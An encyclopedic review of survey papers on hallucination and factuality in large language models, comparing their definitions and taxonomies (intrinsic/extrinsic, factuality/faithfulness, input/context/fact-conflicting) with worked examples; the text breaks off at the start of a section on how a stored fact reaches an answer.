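# Surveys of hallucination and factuality research in large language models

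## What hallucination surveys are and the terms they use

A large language model is a computer program that writes text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. A hallucination is a passage of that text that reads fluently but is false or unsupported by the information the model had. Since 2022 researchers have published many papers on why this happens and how to reduce it, and far fewer survey papers, which collect the research, define its terms and sort it into categories. Newcomers tend to start with the surveys, and people who build tests and methods cite their definitions, so it matters whether the surveys chose good categories.

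### How a model writes, and how it goes wrong

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually from among the likeliest, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text of T tokens is the product of these single steps:

P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

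Developers train the model on trillions of tokens, mostly from the web, by adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the text. They then tune it on sample answers and people's ratings of its replies.

The basic procedure never checks a sentence against anything. A document the user pastes in makes words that fit it more probable, but it does not rule out others. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), one of the main surveys, describes giving Meta's Llama 3.1 70B several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asking which temple in Japan Jobs's mentor had returned to. The model answered Eihei-ji, which the paragraphs did not mention.

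A model can make factual errors when it has no source document to work from. In another of their examples, a user asks who the mother of Afonso II of Portugal was. The model answers Queen Urraca of Castile, but the correct answer is Dulce of Barcelona. Urraca was the king's wife, so her name probably appears near his in much of the training text, and the model produced a plausible continuation that was false. Web text also contains many invented or outdated claims, and a model can reproduce them accurately and still be wrong.

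*New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, attributes the persistence of hallucinations to the way models predict text word by word. It distinguishes them on this basis from human misinformation, which researchers usually trace to bias, motivated reasoning or an intent to deceive. The explanation is incomplete, since the same process also produces correct answers. Most of the surveys' discussion of causes tries to explain why it produces a correct answer in some cases and a hallucination in others.

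### The basic terms

The source is the text or data that a model receives to work from. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for a summary of a paragraph about playing basketball with a friend named Hill, and the summary gives the friend's name as Lucas. The paragraph is the source. Researchers call output faithful when it agrees with the source or the user's input, so this summary is unfaithful.

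Parametric knowledge is information a model stores in its weights. A model uses parametric knowledge when a user asks for the capital of Saudi Arabia and it answers "Riyadh" without a document to consult. The standard for such an answer is factuality, meaning agreement with facts about the world.

A model's output can be faithful to its source without being factual, as when it accurately summarizes a false news story. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives an example of the reverse, in which a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. That date may well be right, but it is not in the reference text. Whether the answer contains a hallucination depends on what one checks it against, and a good part of the disagreement among the surveys comes from this choice.

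In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search tool finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. Many chatbots do this when they search the web. For example, a chatbot asked for last night's football score can look up a match report published after its training ended. RAG can improve accuracy, but it also introduces another source of error, because the model can misstate the contents of a retrieved document as well as get facts from its training wrong.

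An abstention is a response that declines to answer or says that the model does not know. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked to introduce the most popular task in language processing in 2022. It apologises, says it doesn't know and suggests using a search engine. They classify this response as a defect called "under-informativeness". That seems right if the model could have answered, but if it couldn't, abstaining was the best response. A test that marks every "I don't know" as a failure doesn't distinguish between these cases.

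Calibration is agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Take all the answers to which a model attaches 80% confidence: if the model is well calibrated, about 80 in every 100 of them are correct. Formally,

P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p, for every value of p.

Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that answers 30% of questions correctly and reports 30% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated but not very useful. However, the reliability of abstention depends on calibration, because a rule such as "answer only above 75% confidence" is only as good as the model's confidence figures. Alansari and Luqman point out the same problem with methods that detect hallucinations from a model's uncertainty, which often miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

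Zhang and colleagues distinguish hallucination from other faults, such as ambiguity, incompleteness and bias. If a user asks for the capital of France, "London" is a hallucination, while "the capital of a European country" is true but useless, and they class it as ambiguous. Instructions for changing a tyre are incomplete if they stop after two of a stated four steps. Describing the typical primary school teacher as a patient, nurturing woman counts as bias.

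Fiction is harder to classify. Alansari and Luqman distinguish hallucination from creativity by arguing that creativity is deliberate and goal-directed, while neither the designer nor the user wants a hallucination. They acknowledge a grey area between the two, which is wide. The same invented biography could be a good answer for a novelist and a dangerous one for a journalist, so the text alone is not enough to tell whether it is a hallucination.

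### Where the word came from

Computer vision researchers used the word "hallucination" before language researchers did, and for them it described something useful. Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade's *Hallucinating Faces* (2000) presented a method for sharpening low-resolution photographs of faces by guessing the missing detail from what other faces look like.

In text generation, "hallucination" became a term for a fault. Researchers in machine translation and automatic summarisation used it for output that departed from the source text. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2023) recorded this usage, defining hallucination as output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source content provided. This definition is workable for translation systems because the translation can always be compared with a source sentence.

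General chatbots broke that arrangement. Much of the time a user asks a question and supplies no document at all, so there is nothing to be unfaithful to. Zhang and colleagues argue that the definition had "considerably expanded" for this reason, and they count conflict with established world knowledge as hallucination alongside conflict with the input. They also report that most recent research deals with errors of fact. Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, go straight to the world in their opening description, "plausible yet nonfactual content". So within about two years the word's usual meaning moved from disagreement with a text to disagreement with reality. (Some researchers object to the word altogether, since in psychology it means a false perception and a language model perceives nothing.)

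Errors also became harder to spot. The n-gram models that preceded neural networks predicted each word from the few before it and often produced obvious nonsense. Alansari and Luqman point out that nobody needed a special method to catch it. Zhang and colleagues cite work on medicine and law in which even specialists had trouble telling a model's fabrications from the truth.

### The main surveys

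A survey groups selected papers from a literature and summarises each group. Few surveys aim mainly to report new experiments. The grouping is usually the part that other people reuse, including in later surveys. For example, Alansari and Luqman based their scheme of mitigation methods partly on earlier ones by Huang and colleagues and by Tonmoy and colleagues, whose January 2024 survey covers only mitigation.

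The first of these surveys, by Ji and colleagues, mainly covers systems built for a single task. Four more appeared between September and November 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Zhang's and Huang's teams wrote two of them. Rawte and colleagues wrote another, on large "foundation models" of several kinds, and Wang and colleagues wrote one organised around factuality. The latest survey, *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026), covers hallucination across a model's "lifecycle", from its data to its use.

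| Survey | First posted, then published | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | February 2022; *ACM Computing Surveys*, March 2023 | Metrics and mitigation in general, then five tasks: summarisation, dialogue, question answering, turning data into text, translation |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 September 2023; *Computational Linguistics*, December 2025 | Detection, explanation and mitigation in language models, mainly for errors of fact |
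| Rawte and colleagues | September 2023 | Models for images, video and audio as well as text |
| Wang and colleagues | October 2023 | Factuality: how to evaluate it, analyse it and improve it |
| Huang and colleagues | November 2023; *ACM Transactions on Information Systems*, January 2025 | Types, causes, detection and mitigation, with methods matched to causes |
| Tonmoy and colleagues | January 2024 | Mitigation: prompting, RAG, self-refinement, decoding |
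| Alansari and Luqman | 2025; *Computer Science Review*, August 2026 | Causes at six stages of development, five families of detection method, four of mitigation |
| Lamba and colleagues | 2026 | Cause, detection, mitigation and prevention, each across data, training and use |

The way a survey selects papers affects how far readers can rely on its summary. Zhang and colleagues say that they selected papers with novel insights, robust experimental results or reliable evaluation methods, and favoured recent ones. These are judgements of quality, and although they may have been good ones, another team could apply the same criteria and choose different papers.

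Lamba and colleagues conducted their survey like a medical review, with a flow diagram modelled on PRISMA, a standard for reporting reviews, under which reviewers account for every paper they exclude. They searched IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library, Google Scholar and the preprint server arXiv for phrases such as "LLM hallucination" and "factual inconsistency in generative models", limited to 2020–2025. The search returned 157 candidates, of which 112 remained after screening by title and abstract. They then removed 7 duplicates, 5 papers that did not meet the language rule, and 58 whose full text was unavailable. They read the remaining 42 in full and included 30 in the final set.

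The paper counts add up, and a reader can see where each paper went, which a statement about novel insights does not allow. The selection may still be poor. More than half of the papers that passed the first screening were dropped because the full text was unavailable, which is odd in a field where so many researchers post free copies. Thirty papers is also a small number for a scheme of twelve cells (four stages by three phases), even though one paper can count towards several cells. The survey acknowledges that its summary tables often show one representative study for a technique, with related work left to the discussion, and that sorting papers into stages involved some interpretation.

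The tables that compare a survey with earlier ones also deserve some scepticism, because authors choose features that their own survey has. Alansari and Luqman score eleven earlier surveys on eight features, and only their own has all eight. Lamba and colleagues score ten earlier surveys on thirteen aspects. Only their own has all thirteen, and the survey by Rawte and colleagues has none. In the Lamba table, *Siren's Song* is marked as not covering detection, although detection is the first subject mentioned in its abstract. A 2023 survey by Ye and colleagues is marked the same way, although Alansari and Luqman credit it with a new taxonomy of detection methods.

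Citation counts are a poor guide to the recent surveys because there has been little time for other papers to cite them. Alansari and Luqman both work at King Fahd University of Petroleum and Minerals, whose research portal lists four Scopus citations for the journal version of their survey. A count for the journal version can also leave out papers that cite the preprint, which for these surveys was the version people had for a year or more.

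Several surveys appeared in journals more than a year after they were first posted as preprints. Zhang and colleagues posted *Siren's Song* on 3 September 2023, revised it three weeks later, and then didn't update the public preprint for almost two years. The journal received the manuscript in September 2024, accepted it in June 2025, and published it in the December 2025 issue, 27 months after the first posting. Huang and colleagues waited about 14 months, and Ji and colleagues about 13.

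The text of *Siren's Song* changed after its first release. Its Steve Jobs example uses Llama 3.1, which Meta released in July 2024, so the example cannot have been in the version that researchers cited during the survey's first ten months. The survey by Ji and colleagues is fuller as a preprint than as a journal article. The journal abstract lists five tasks and no part on large language models. A later preprint adds that part, along with a section on systems that combine images and text. Someone who cites the 2023 article for a claim about chatbots may therefore be citing material that appears only in the preprint.

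## How the main surveys divide hallucinations into types

Later papers on hallucination mostly take their types from one of three surveys. Ji and colleagues sort errors by how they relate to a source. Huang and colleagues separate errors about the world from departures from the user's input. Zhang and colleagues sort errors by whether the output conflicts with the input, the model's own earlier text, or known facts. For the most common errors, the three schemes differ mostly in wording, but they classify some simple cases differently, such as a summary that corrects a wrong date.

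### Intrinsic and extrinsic

The oldest of these terms come from research on summarisation. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, counted a summary as hallucinated if any stretch of words in it lacked support in the source document. They split hallucinations by where the content came from. An intrinsic hallucination combines material from the document wrongly. One source article reported that Zac Goldsmith had become the Conservative candidate for mayor of London, with Sadiq Khan as his likely rival, and one system's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". The article mentions both Khan and the office, but does not say that he had held it. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that the document does not contain. Another system renamed Goldsmith "Nigel", and a third correctly added that the election was in 2016.

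To find out how common each kind was, the team asked three annotators to mark the hallucinated words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. The summaries came from four systems and from the BBC's own journalists. Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained a hallucination that all three annotators had marked, as did 77% of the journalists' summaries. Each journalist's summary was the introductory sentence of the article, and it often gave facts that the rest of the article did not repeat.

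The team presumed that the journalists' additions were true and checked only the systems' additions, using Wikipedia and Google Search. Over 90% of the systems' extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about whether an extrinsic hallucination is true unless they know who wrote it, since it was very probably false if it came from one of these early systems and very probably true if it came from a BBC journalist. Intrinsic hallucinations can also be true. For example, a journalist produces one by writing "President Obama" when the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them.

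Ji and colleagues kept the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but defined them differently. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination is one that the source can neither support nor contradict. In their main example of an intrinsic hallucination, an article states that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but its summary gives the year as 2021. In their extrinsic example, scientists quoted in an article say that a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready that year, although clinical trials have started. The summary says that China has already started trials, which the article can neither support nor contradict because it does not mention China.

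Ji's team credits the categories to earlier work, including that of Maynez and colleagues, but the two tests can classify the same example in opposite ways. The year 2021 does not appear in the Ebola passage, so it is extrinsic by the 2020 test, like "2016" and "Nigel". The phrase "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan" is intrinsic by the 2020 test, but nothing in the article confirms or contradicts it, which should make it extrinsic for Ji's team. Later papers generally use the contradiction test. *Challenges in Domain-Specific Abstractive Summarization and How to Overcome them* (2023) classifies an error as intrinsic when a summary moves a 2020 earthquake to 2015, and as extrinsic when it adds a flood that the document never mentions. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) applies the same test to chatbots. *Tracing Hallucinations in LLM Reasoning for UML Class Diagram Generation* (October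 2026), a paper about software diagrams, still introduces its subject with Ji's two types.

The contradiction test has one real advantage, which is easiest to see in symbols. Let D be the source and c a single claim in the output:

- c is supported if D implies c
- c is an intrinsic hallucination if D implies not-c
- c is an extrinsic hallucination if D implies neither c nor not-c

As long as D does not contradict itself, every claim falls under exactly one of these lines. None of the other schemes is as tidy. (A whole summary can still contain both kinds. In the 2020 data, with its older test, roughly one machine summary in twelve did.)

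Not all of the examples that Ji's team list as intrinsic contradict the source, though. In one, a Chinese sentence means "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday", and the system's translation says that Jerry didn't go to the bookstore. The translation is wrong, but both statements could be true. "Contradicts" has to mean something looser here, such as "could not pass for a version of".

Ji and colleagues stress that extrinsic content is not always wrong. It may come from correct outside knowledge and can make a summary more informative. Maynez and colleagues had gone further, arguing that hallucinations are acceptable in a summary if they are true and improve it, much as a good sports report draws on the writer's understanding of the game. According to Ji and colleagues, most researchers remained wary because a reader cannot check the added material against the source. Tolerance is low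 for summaries and for text generated from data tables, but higher for casual conversation, where a system that only repeated what it had been told would be dull.

Measuring everything against the source has odd results. A model can recite a real person's email address or phone number from its training data, and Ji's survey counts this as a form of hallucination because the information was not in the input, even though it may be accurate. Most people would say the problem is the breach of privacy.

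### Tasks with no source

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination depends on having a source, and Ji and colleagues already had trouble applying it to question answering, where they found no standard definition of hallucination. They observed that the literature mostly treated world knowledge as the source, and their own examples use Wikipedia. One system describes the Dow Jones Industrial Average as an index of 30 stock indexes. They call this answer intrinsic because it contradicts Wikipedia, which says 30 companies. Another system defines a Sadducee as someone who acts deceitfully, which they call extrinsic because the source documents do not verify it.

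Replacing D with world knowledge changes what the types mean. As D grows, fewer claims fall in the "neither" group, because a larger source settles more questions. The sentence about Chinese vaccine trials is an extrinsic hallucination relative to one news article, but it is not a hallucination relative to everything on record about 2020, which supports it. Most false statements about settled matters become intrinsic, and only claims that nobody can check remain extrinsic. The Sadducee answer is already hard to classify, because an encyclopedia that describes the Sadducees as a Jewish sect arguably contradicts the definition of a Sadducee as a deceitful person.

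World knowledge also differs from a source document in that nobody has a complete copy, parts of it go out of date, and authorities disagree about other parts. Some researchers have responded by redefining "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". *Through the Lens of Core Competency* (2023), a survey of how to evaluate language models, defines an intrinsic hallucination as one that is unfaithful to a given context and an extrinsic hallucination as an untruth about the world produced without any source. An extrinsic hallucination is false by this definition, but it could be true and useful by the one Ji's team uses.

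### Factuality and faithfulness

Huang and colleagues define hallucinations against two references from the start, which avoids stretching the word "source". A factuality hallucination does not match facts about the world, while a faithfulness hallucination departs from what the user supplied or from the model's own reasoning. Both types have subtypes.

The survey divides factuality hallucinations into contradictions and fabrications. Contradictions can be entity errors or relation errors. In an entity error, the model names the wrong entity, such as when it credits Thomas Edison instead of Alexander Graham Bell with inventing the telephone. In a relation error, the model names the right entities but gets the relation between them wrong, such as when it says that Edison invented the light bulb, when in fact he improved existing designs.

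These examples show that the two types are hard to separate, since both sentences have the form "Edison invented X". Edison also improved the telephone, by giving it a better transmitter, so an annotator could instead correct the first sentence by replacing "invented" with "improved" and call it a relation error. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, use the same two labels and have a similar problem with dates. They call a wrong announcement date for a Nokia phone an entity error, and the false statement that Aaron Gillespie was born before Nathan Leone a relation error. But a model can easily get the order wrong because it has one of the two birth dates wrong.

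Fabrication also has two forms. An unverifiable claim has no evidence to support it. For example, a model asked about the environmental effects of building the Eiffel Tower says that construction led to the extinction of the Parisian tiger. An overclaim asserts more than the evidence allows, such as that the tower's construction is widely recognised as the start of the global green architecture movement. The distinction between fabricated and contradicted claims is also unclear. A zoologist would call the tiger claim false. Li and colleagues class the statement that exercise is the only way to lose weight as an overclaim, but anyone who has lost weight by dieting contradicts it. Whether a claim counts as contradicted or unverifiable depends a good deal on how readily the checker treats missing evidence as evidence against it.

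The faithfulness side has three subtypes:

- Instruction inconsistency: a user asks for a Spanish translation of the question "What is the capital of France?", and the model answers the question in English.
- Context inconsistency: the user's text places the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, and the model's summary puts it among mountain ranges.
- Logical inconsistency: the model works through the equation 2x + 3 = 11 by sensible steps and then gives a value for x that does not follow from them.

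Context inconsistency covers both details that the model adds and details that it gets wrong. It therefore merges two types that Ji's team had kept apart, and it loses the observation that additions are sometimes welcome. Perhaps for this reason, Alansari and Luqman present both schemes in their 2025 survey.

### Input, context and facts

Zhang and colleagues divide hallucinations into three types. One of these, input-conflicting hallucination, covers anything that departs from the user's input, which they divide into an instruction and the material to work on. The summary that renames Hill as Lucas conflicts with the material. They say a conflict with the instruction typically reflects a misunderstanding of what the user wanted. Details the input doesn't mention also count, so they call the Eihei-ji answer a clear case of input conflict, regardless of whether the answer is true.

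In a context-conflicting hallucination, the model contradicts its own earlier output. Asked about the commissioner of the NBA, the American basketball league, a model writes about Adam Silver for several sentences and then refers to him as Stern, the name of a previous commissioner. The word "context" is a trap for anyone reading two surveys together, since for Huang and colleagues it means text that the user provided. (At least one later paper, *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (2025), describes Zhang's type with Huang's meaning.)

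The third type, fact-conflicting hallucination, includes both the false answer about Afonso II's mother and every claim that established knowledge cannot verify. Zhang and colleagues report that many researchers would exempt unverifiable statements that agree with common sense, such as an idea for a research paper. Zhang and colleagues include these statements to have "a clear and actionable standard", but they concede that such an idea may be harmless and that the question needs more discussion.

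The rule is clear, but it applies the label "fact-conflicting" even to statements that conflict with no fact. A model that proposes a sensible new experiment gets the same label as one that invents a queen's son. I expect users who ask for ideas to find this perverse. A narrower rule could have limited the label to unverifiable statements that the model presents as established fact, which would include the claim about the Parisian tiger but not the proposed experiment.

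*The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Rawte, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023), a separate paper from Rawte's survey of foundation models, divides hallucinations differently. Its six types mostly name what the model got wrong or made up: a number, an acronym, a place, a time, a person or a quotation. The paper also grades severity as mild, moderate or alarming, and records whether the user's prompt was true. Its dataset contains 75,000 passages written by fifteen models. Invented quotations were the most common type, probably in part because the prompts were *New York Times* tweets and headlines from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. An editor could use the list to decide where to look first, but it is less helpful for deciding whether something is a hallucination at all. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly names Paris as the capital of France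 and adds that it is also the world fashion capital.

### How the categories correspond

The table sets the three surveys' categories side by side, along with the reference that someone checking the output would need.

| Error | Ji and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Reference needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts a document the user supplied | Intrinsic | Context inconsistency | Input-conflicting | The document |
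| Adds something the document does not settle | Extrinsic | Context inconsistency | Input-conflicting | The document |
| Ignores the instruction | No category of its own | Instruction inconsistency | Input-conflicting | The instruction |
| Contradicts the model's own earlier text | Intrinsic (in dialogue) | Logical inconsistency (in reasoning) | Context-conflicting | The output so far |
| States a falsehood, with no document supplied | Intrinsic, if world knowledge is the source | Factual contradiction: entity or relation error | Fact-conflicting | Accepted facts, as of a given date |
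| States something nobody can verify, with no document supplied | Extrinsic, if world knowledge is the source | Factual fabrication: unverifiability or overclaim | Fact-conflicting | A search of the available sources that finds nothing |

The categories correspond only roughly, and the last row is the hardest to apply. A checker can show that a summary contradicts a document by pointing to a sentence, but showing that a claim is unverifiable means searching for evidence and finding none, and a more patient checker might have found some. Li and colleagues reasonably label a book title unverifiable because they could find no trace of the book, but that label depends on their search as well as on the book.

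### A misdated event

Suppose the Ebola article contains a misprint that gives the year the FDA approved the vaccine as 2021 instead of 2019. If a model summarises the article and writes 2019 without mentioning the change, its summary is factual but unfaithful to the article. A summary that copies the misprint is faithful to the article but false.

| Scheme | Summary says 2019 | Summary says 2021 |
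|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues | Extrinsic hallucination | No hallucination |
| Ji and colleagues | Intrinsic hallucination | No hallucination |
| Huang and colleagues | Faithfulness: context inconsistency | Factuality: entity error |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input-conflicting | Fact-conflicting |

The source-based definitions in the first two rows imply that the model should have copied the mistake. This is right for a lawyer who wants a summary of a witness statement. The lawyer needs to know that the witness gave the wrong date, and a model that corrects the date without saying so removes evidence of the error. But someone who only wants to know when the vaccine became available is better off with 2019.

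Maynez and colleagues are not quite consistent about this case. They define a "factual hallucination" as correct information that the document does not contain, which describes the 2019 summary exactly. But they told the annotators who judged truth that a summary contradicting its document was not factual, so an annotator who followed that instruction would have marked the correct year as wrong. Any such cases are counted among the over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations reported as erroneous, which would make that figure slightly too high. There were probably few of them, since BBC articles do not often misdate events.

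In the other two rows, the model hallucinates whichever year it gives if both surveys' definitions are taken literally, because 2019 conflicts with the input and 2021 conflicts with the facts. The model can avoid both conflicts by attributing the date, since "the article gives the year as 2021" is both faithful and true. The most helpful summary would add that the real year was 2019, but on a strict reading of the definition from Ji's team, that addition is a hallucination because it contradicts the source.

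*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark paper that redefines extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the training data, gives an example very similar to this one. A document places the 2024 Olympics in Cape Town, the user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model says Paris. The paper says the answer may be factual but is hallucinated. That seems right, largely because the user said "according to the doc" and so specified the reference for the answer, which a bare request for a summary does not do.

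### Overlaps, gaps and doubtful members

The misdated event shows that an answer can agree with one reference and conflict with the other. An answer can also conflict with several references at once. If the user supplies the correct article and the model writes 2021, the sentence contradicts both the input and the facts, and neither Huang's scheme nor Zhang's has a rule for which label takes priority. Zhang's context-conflicting type nearly always brings a fact-conflicting error with it, because when a model asserts a claim about the world and later denies it, one of the two statements must be false. The exception is fiction, where a character's eyes can change colour between chapters without contradicting any fact about the world.

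The lists also have gaps, including in how they handle omissions. Zhang and colleagues treat incompleteness as a separate problem, while Li and colleagues make it one of their six types of hallucination, with the example of a model that lists eight books when the user asked for ten. To measure hallucination, Li and colleagues have GPT-4 extract the factual statements from an answer and judge each as true, false or unknown, and they count only the false ones. Missing books leave no statement to extract, and unverifiable claims, another of the six types, would presumably be judged unknown. Their automatic measure therefore mostly misses at least two of the six types.

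Huang's and Zhang's schemes also lack a separate type for outdated answers, which would have to count as ordinary factual errors. Li and colleagues include one. One of their examples, from January 2024, is a model that names Donald Trump as the current president of the United States, when Joe Biden held the office. A year later the same sentence was true again, so a label of this kind means little without the date it was applied.

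Some errors fit a category but perhaps shouldn't be in the scheme. One is the wrong value of x, which Huang and colleagues classify as a faithfulness error, although it also contradicts arithmetic, which is established fact. *Hallucination-aware Optimization for Large Language Model-empowered Communications* (2024) classifies a similar error, a miscount of the letter t in "Artificial Intelligence", as fact-conflicting. The same paper also distinguishes hallucinations from mere syntax or symbol mistakes, and it is unclear which of these a miscount is.

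An algebra slip counts as a hallucination if the category groups errors by their effect on a reader, who gets a fluent, confident and wrong answer. The case is much weaker if the category groups errors by what went wrong in the model. The equation contained everything the model needed, and the model invented no information but failed to carry out a step. Calling this a reasoning error loses no information and keeps "hallucination" from meaning any mistake.

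The ignored instruction is a weaker candidate for the label "hallucination" on either approach. "The capital of France is Paris" is true, and a user who wanted a Spanish translation can see immediately that they did not get one, so nobody ends up with a false belief. It would be different if the model falsely claimed to have done as asked. Without such a claim, the error is a failure to follow instructions, a term researchers already used.

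### Why the surveys widened the term, and a proposal to unify it

Huang's and Zhang's teams define hallucination broadly. They count factual errors because chatbots often work without a source document. Huang and colleagues add that departures from instructions count too, because developers train chatbots to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues suggest three reasons why research has since concentrated on factual errors: researchers had already studied conflicts with a source at length, factual errors do more damage in practical use, and they are harder to deal with because no single authority exists to check them against.

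I find this a convincing description of what users need. A definition that excluded a chatbot's invented medical fact just because the user hadn't pasted in a textbook would have been useless by 2023. But it is a weaker argument for calling all these failures hallucinations, because users also need chatbots to be polite and quick, and we don't call rudeness or slowness hallucination.

In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, a preprint first posted in December 2025, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) try to reconcile the differing definitions. They propose that every hallucination is inaccurate world modelling that shows in the output. Their opening example is a model that reads "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because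 it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general questions might not, because it is true.

Their answer is that each researcher has assumed a different standard without writing it down. A full definition has to specify these parts:

- W, the reference world: whatever fixes what is true for the task, such as a document, a database or the rules of chess
- V, the view: the part of W that the model can see
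- P, the conflict policy: which source wins when two disagree
- T, a truth function that uses W and P to mark each claim as true, false or unknown

If x is the input, y the output and C(y) the set of claims in y, then

y hallucinates if and only if T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in C(y).

In the Ebola summary, if the policy is that the document overrides everything else, 2019 is a hallucination and 2021 is not. If real-world facts override the document, 2021 is the hallucination and 2019 is not. Exactly one of the two years is wrong under either policy. This improves on the schemes of Huang's and Zhang's teams, which in effect apply two policies at once and so count both years as wrong. The framework does not say which policy to adopt, and Liu and colleagues admit that the choice may be subjective when sources disagree. The lawyer and the patient will still want different summaries,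 but the framework requires evaluators to state their chosen policy explicitly as P.

The proposal is less successful at absorbing the older definitions, although its abstract says it does so. It counts a claim as a hallucination only if the claim is false, not if its truth is unknown. In one example a model invents a population for Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film, and the truth function returns "unknown". By that standard, most of Ji's extrinsic hallucinations are not hallucinations, and neither is the unverifiable content that Zhang and colleagues deliberately included. Both would count again if W were stipulated to be complete, so that anything missing from the document is false. Liu and colleagues do describe the article in their summarisation example as a complete and authoritative account of events. But then the true addition "2016" also counts as false, and the framework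 no longer distinguishes contradicting a source from adding to it.

Ignored instructions are easier to classify. Liu and colleagues say explicitly that a model that has correct beliefs but disregards its goal has made an instruction-following error. By their definition, the English answer to the translation request is therefore not a hallucination. This fits common sense but contradicts both of the larger schemes.

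It is unclear whether the algebra slip counts as a hallucination, because the formula and the text explaining it conflict. Under the formula it does, since a wrong value of x is a false claim. The text, however, limits the term to incorrect beliefs about the reference world and explicitly excludes some other errors, including those of a model that may know it is uncertain but has learned to sound confident. The formula has no term for what the model believes, so it counts a false claim as a hallucination whether it comes from a mistaken belief or a confident guess. If a model states that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature (Jon Fosse did), an evaluator who sees only that sentence cannot tell which of the two produced it.

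For open questions, where no document defines the world W, Liu and colleagues suggest using a bounded and versioned reference, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia or a set of clinical guidelines. This resolves the question about the American president, since everyone would know which year's answer the evaluator wanted. But the test then measures agreement with the snapshot, so a model that has read more recent news can give the correct answer and still be counted as hallucinating, as it was when it corrected the date of the Ebola vaccine.

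## Surveys of factuality and of knowledge stored in models

Other surveys start from knowledge instead of error. They cover which facts a model has, whether it can produce them, and what it does when they are missing or out of date. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) wrote the 44-page *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models*, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) wrote the nine-page *Factuality of Large Language Models*. The two teams have no members in common. *Factuality Challenges in the Era of Large Language Models*, by Augenstein, Baldwin and colleagues (2023), is mostly about the effect of false output on fact-checkers and the public. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2024 under a longer title.

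### What they mean by factuality

Wang and colleagues (2023) define factuality as a model's capability to generate content that follows factual information, including common sense, world knowledge and specialist facts. They consider only undisputed facts that someone could look up in a reliable source, such as a dictionary, a textbook or Wikipedia. Their abstract also defines a "factuality issue" as the probability that a model produces content inconsistent with established facts. The two definitions give different results for a model that answers "I don't know" to everything. Such a model has no factuality issue because it never contradicts a fact, but it also has no factual capability.

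They separate factuality from hallucination because they associate hallucination with baseless content, and factuality with the ability to learn and use facts. If a user asks for a fairy tale about a rabbit and a wolf and gets one about a rabbit and a dog, they call this a hallucination but not a factual error. They list examples of all four combinations:

| | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
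| Factual | Asked for the capital of France, the model adds that Paris is known for the Eiffel Tower | A correct answer |
| Not factual | An entirely fabricated answer | "I don't know", or only "Neil Armstrong" when asked who landed on the Moon with Apollo 11 |

The bottom right cell should hold the best evidence for the distinction, but neither of its examples is false. "I don't know" may be accurate, and Armstrong did land on the Moon. The summary that faithfully copies the misprinted Ebola date would be a better example. The survey omits this case and mostly sets summarisation aside, partly because the documents to summarise often contain false claims, but those are the documents for which readers most need two separate words. The text also treats hallucination as part of the factuality problem, alongside outdated information and specialist knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with a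 cell for output that is hallucinated but factual.

Wang and colleagues (2024) adopt most of this. They define factuality as the ability to generate content consistent with factual information and world knowledge, and they separate it from hallucination because researchers cause confusion by using the two words interchangeably. In their summary, a hallucination lacks grounding in the given source, whereas a factuality error arises when a model fails to learn or use a fact. In their section on models that process images, however, they treat "factuality or hallucination" as one phenomenon, a mismatch between the response and the image. If a model reports a dog in a photograph without one, they call this an error of "existence factuality", although the photograph is a source and their own summary would make the error a hallucination.

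Augenstein and colleagues do not separate hallucination from factuality. They write that models generate false statements "known as hallucinations", and later divide hallucinations into failures of faithfulness and failures of "factualness", meaning correctness about the world. Several of the eighteen authors work for fact-checking organisations, and the paper adds a discussion of what happens after a model gives a false answer. Fact-checkers usually pick up a claim because it is spreading in public, but a chatbot makes its claims in private conversations that nobody else can see. Someone who wants to spread a falsehood can also generate many variants of it, each with too few readers to attract a fact-checker's attention. Augenstein and colleagues are wary of using chatbots to check facts, citing an experiment in which fact-checks by ChatGPT, even accurate ones, did not significantly improve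 people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

### One fact from the training data to the answer

The band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club in Manchester. A model answering from memory can fail to say so because the fact wasn't in its training data, its weights didn't store the fact, the question didn't trigger recall, or the model didn't express the fact in its answer.

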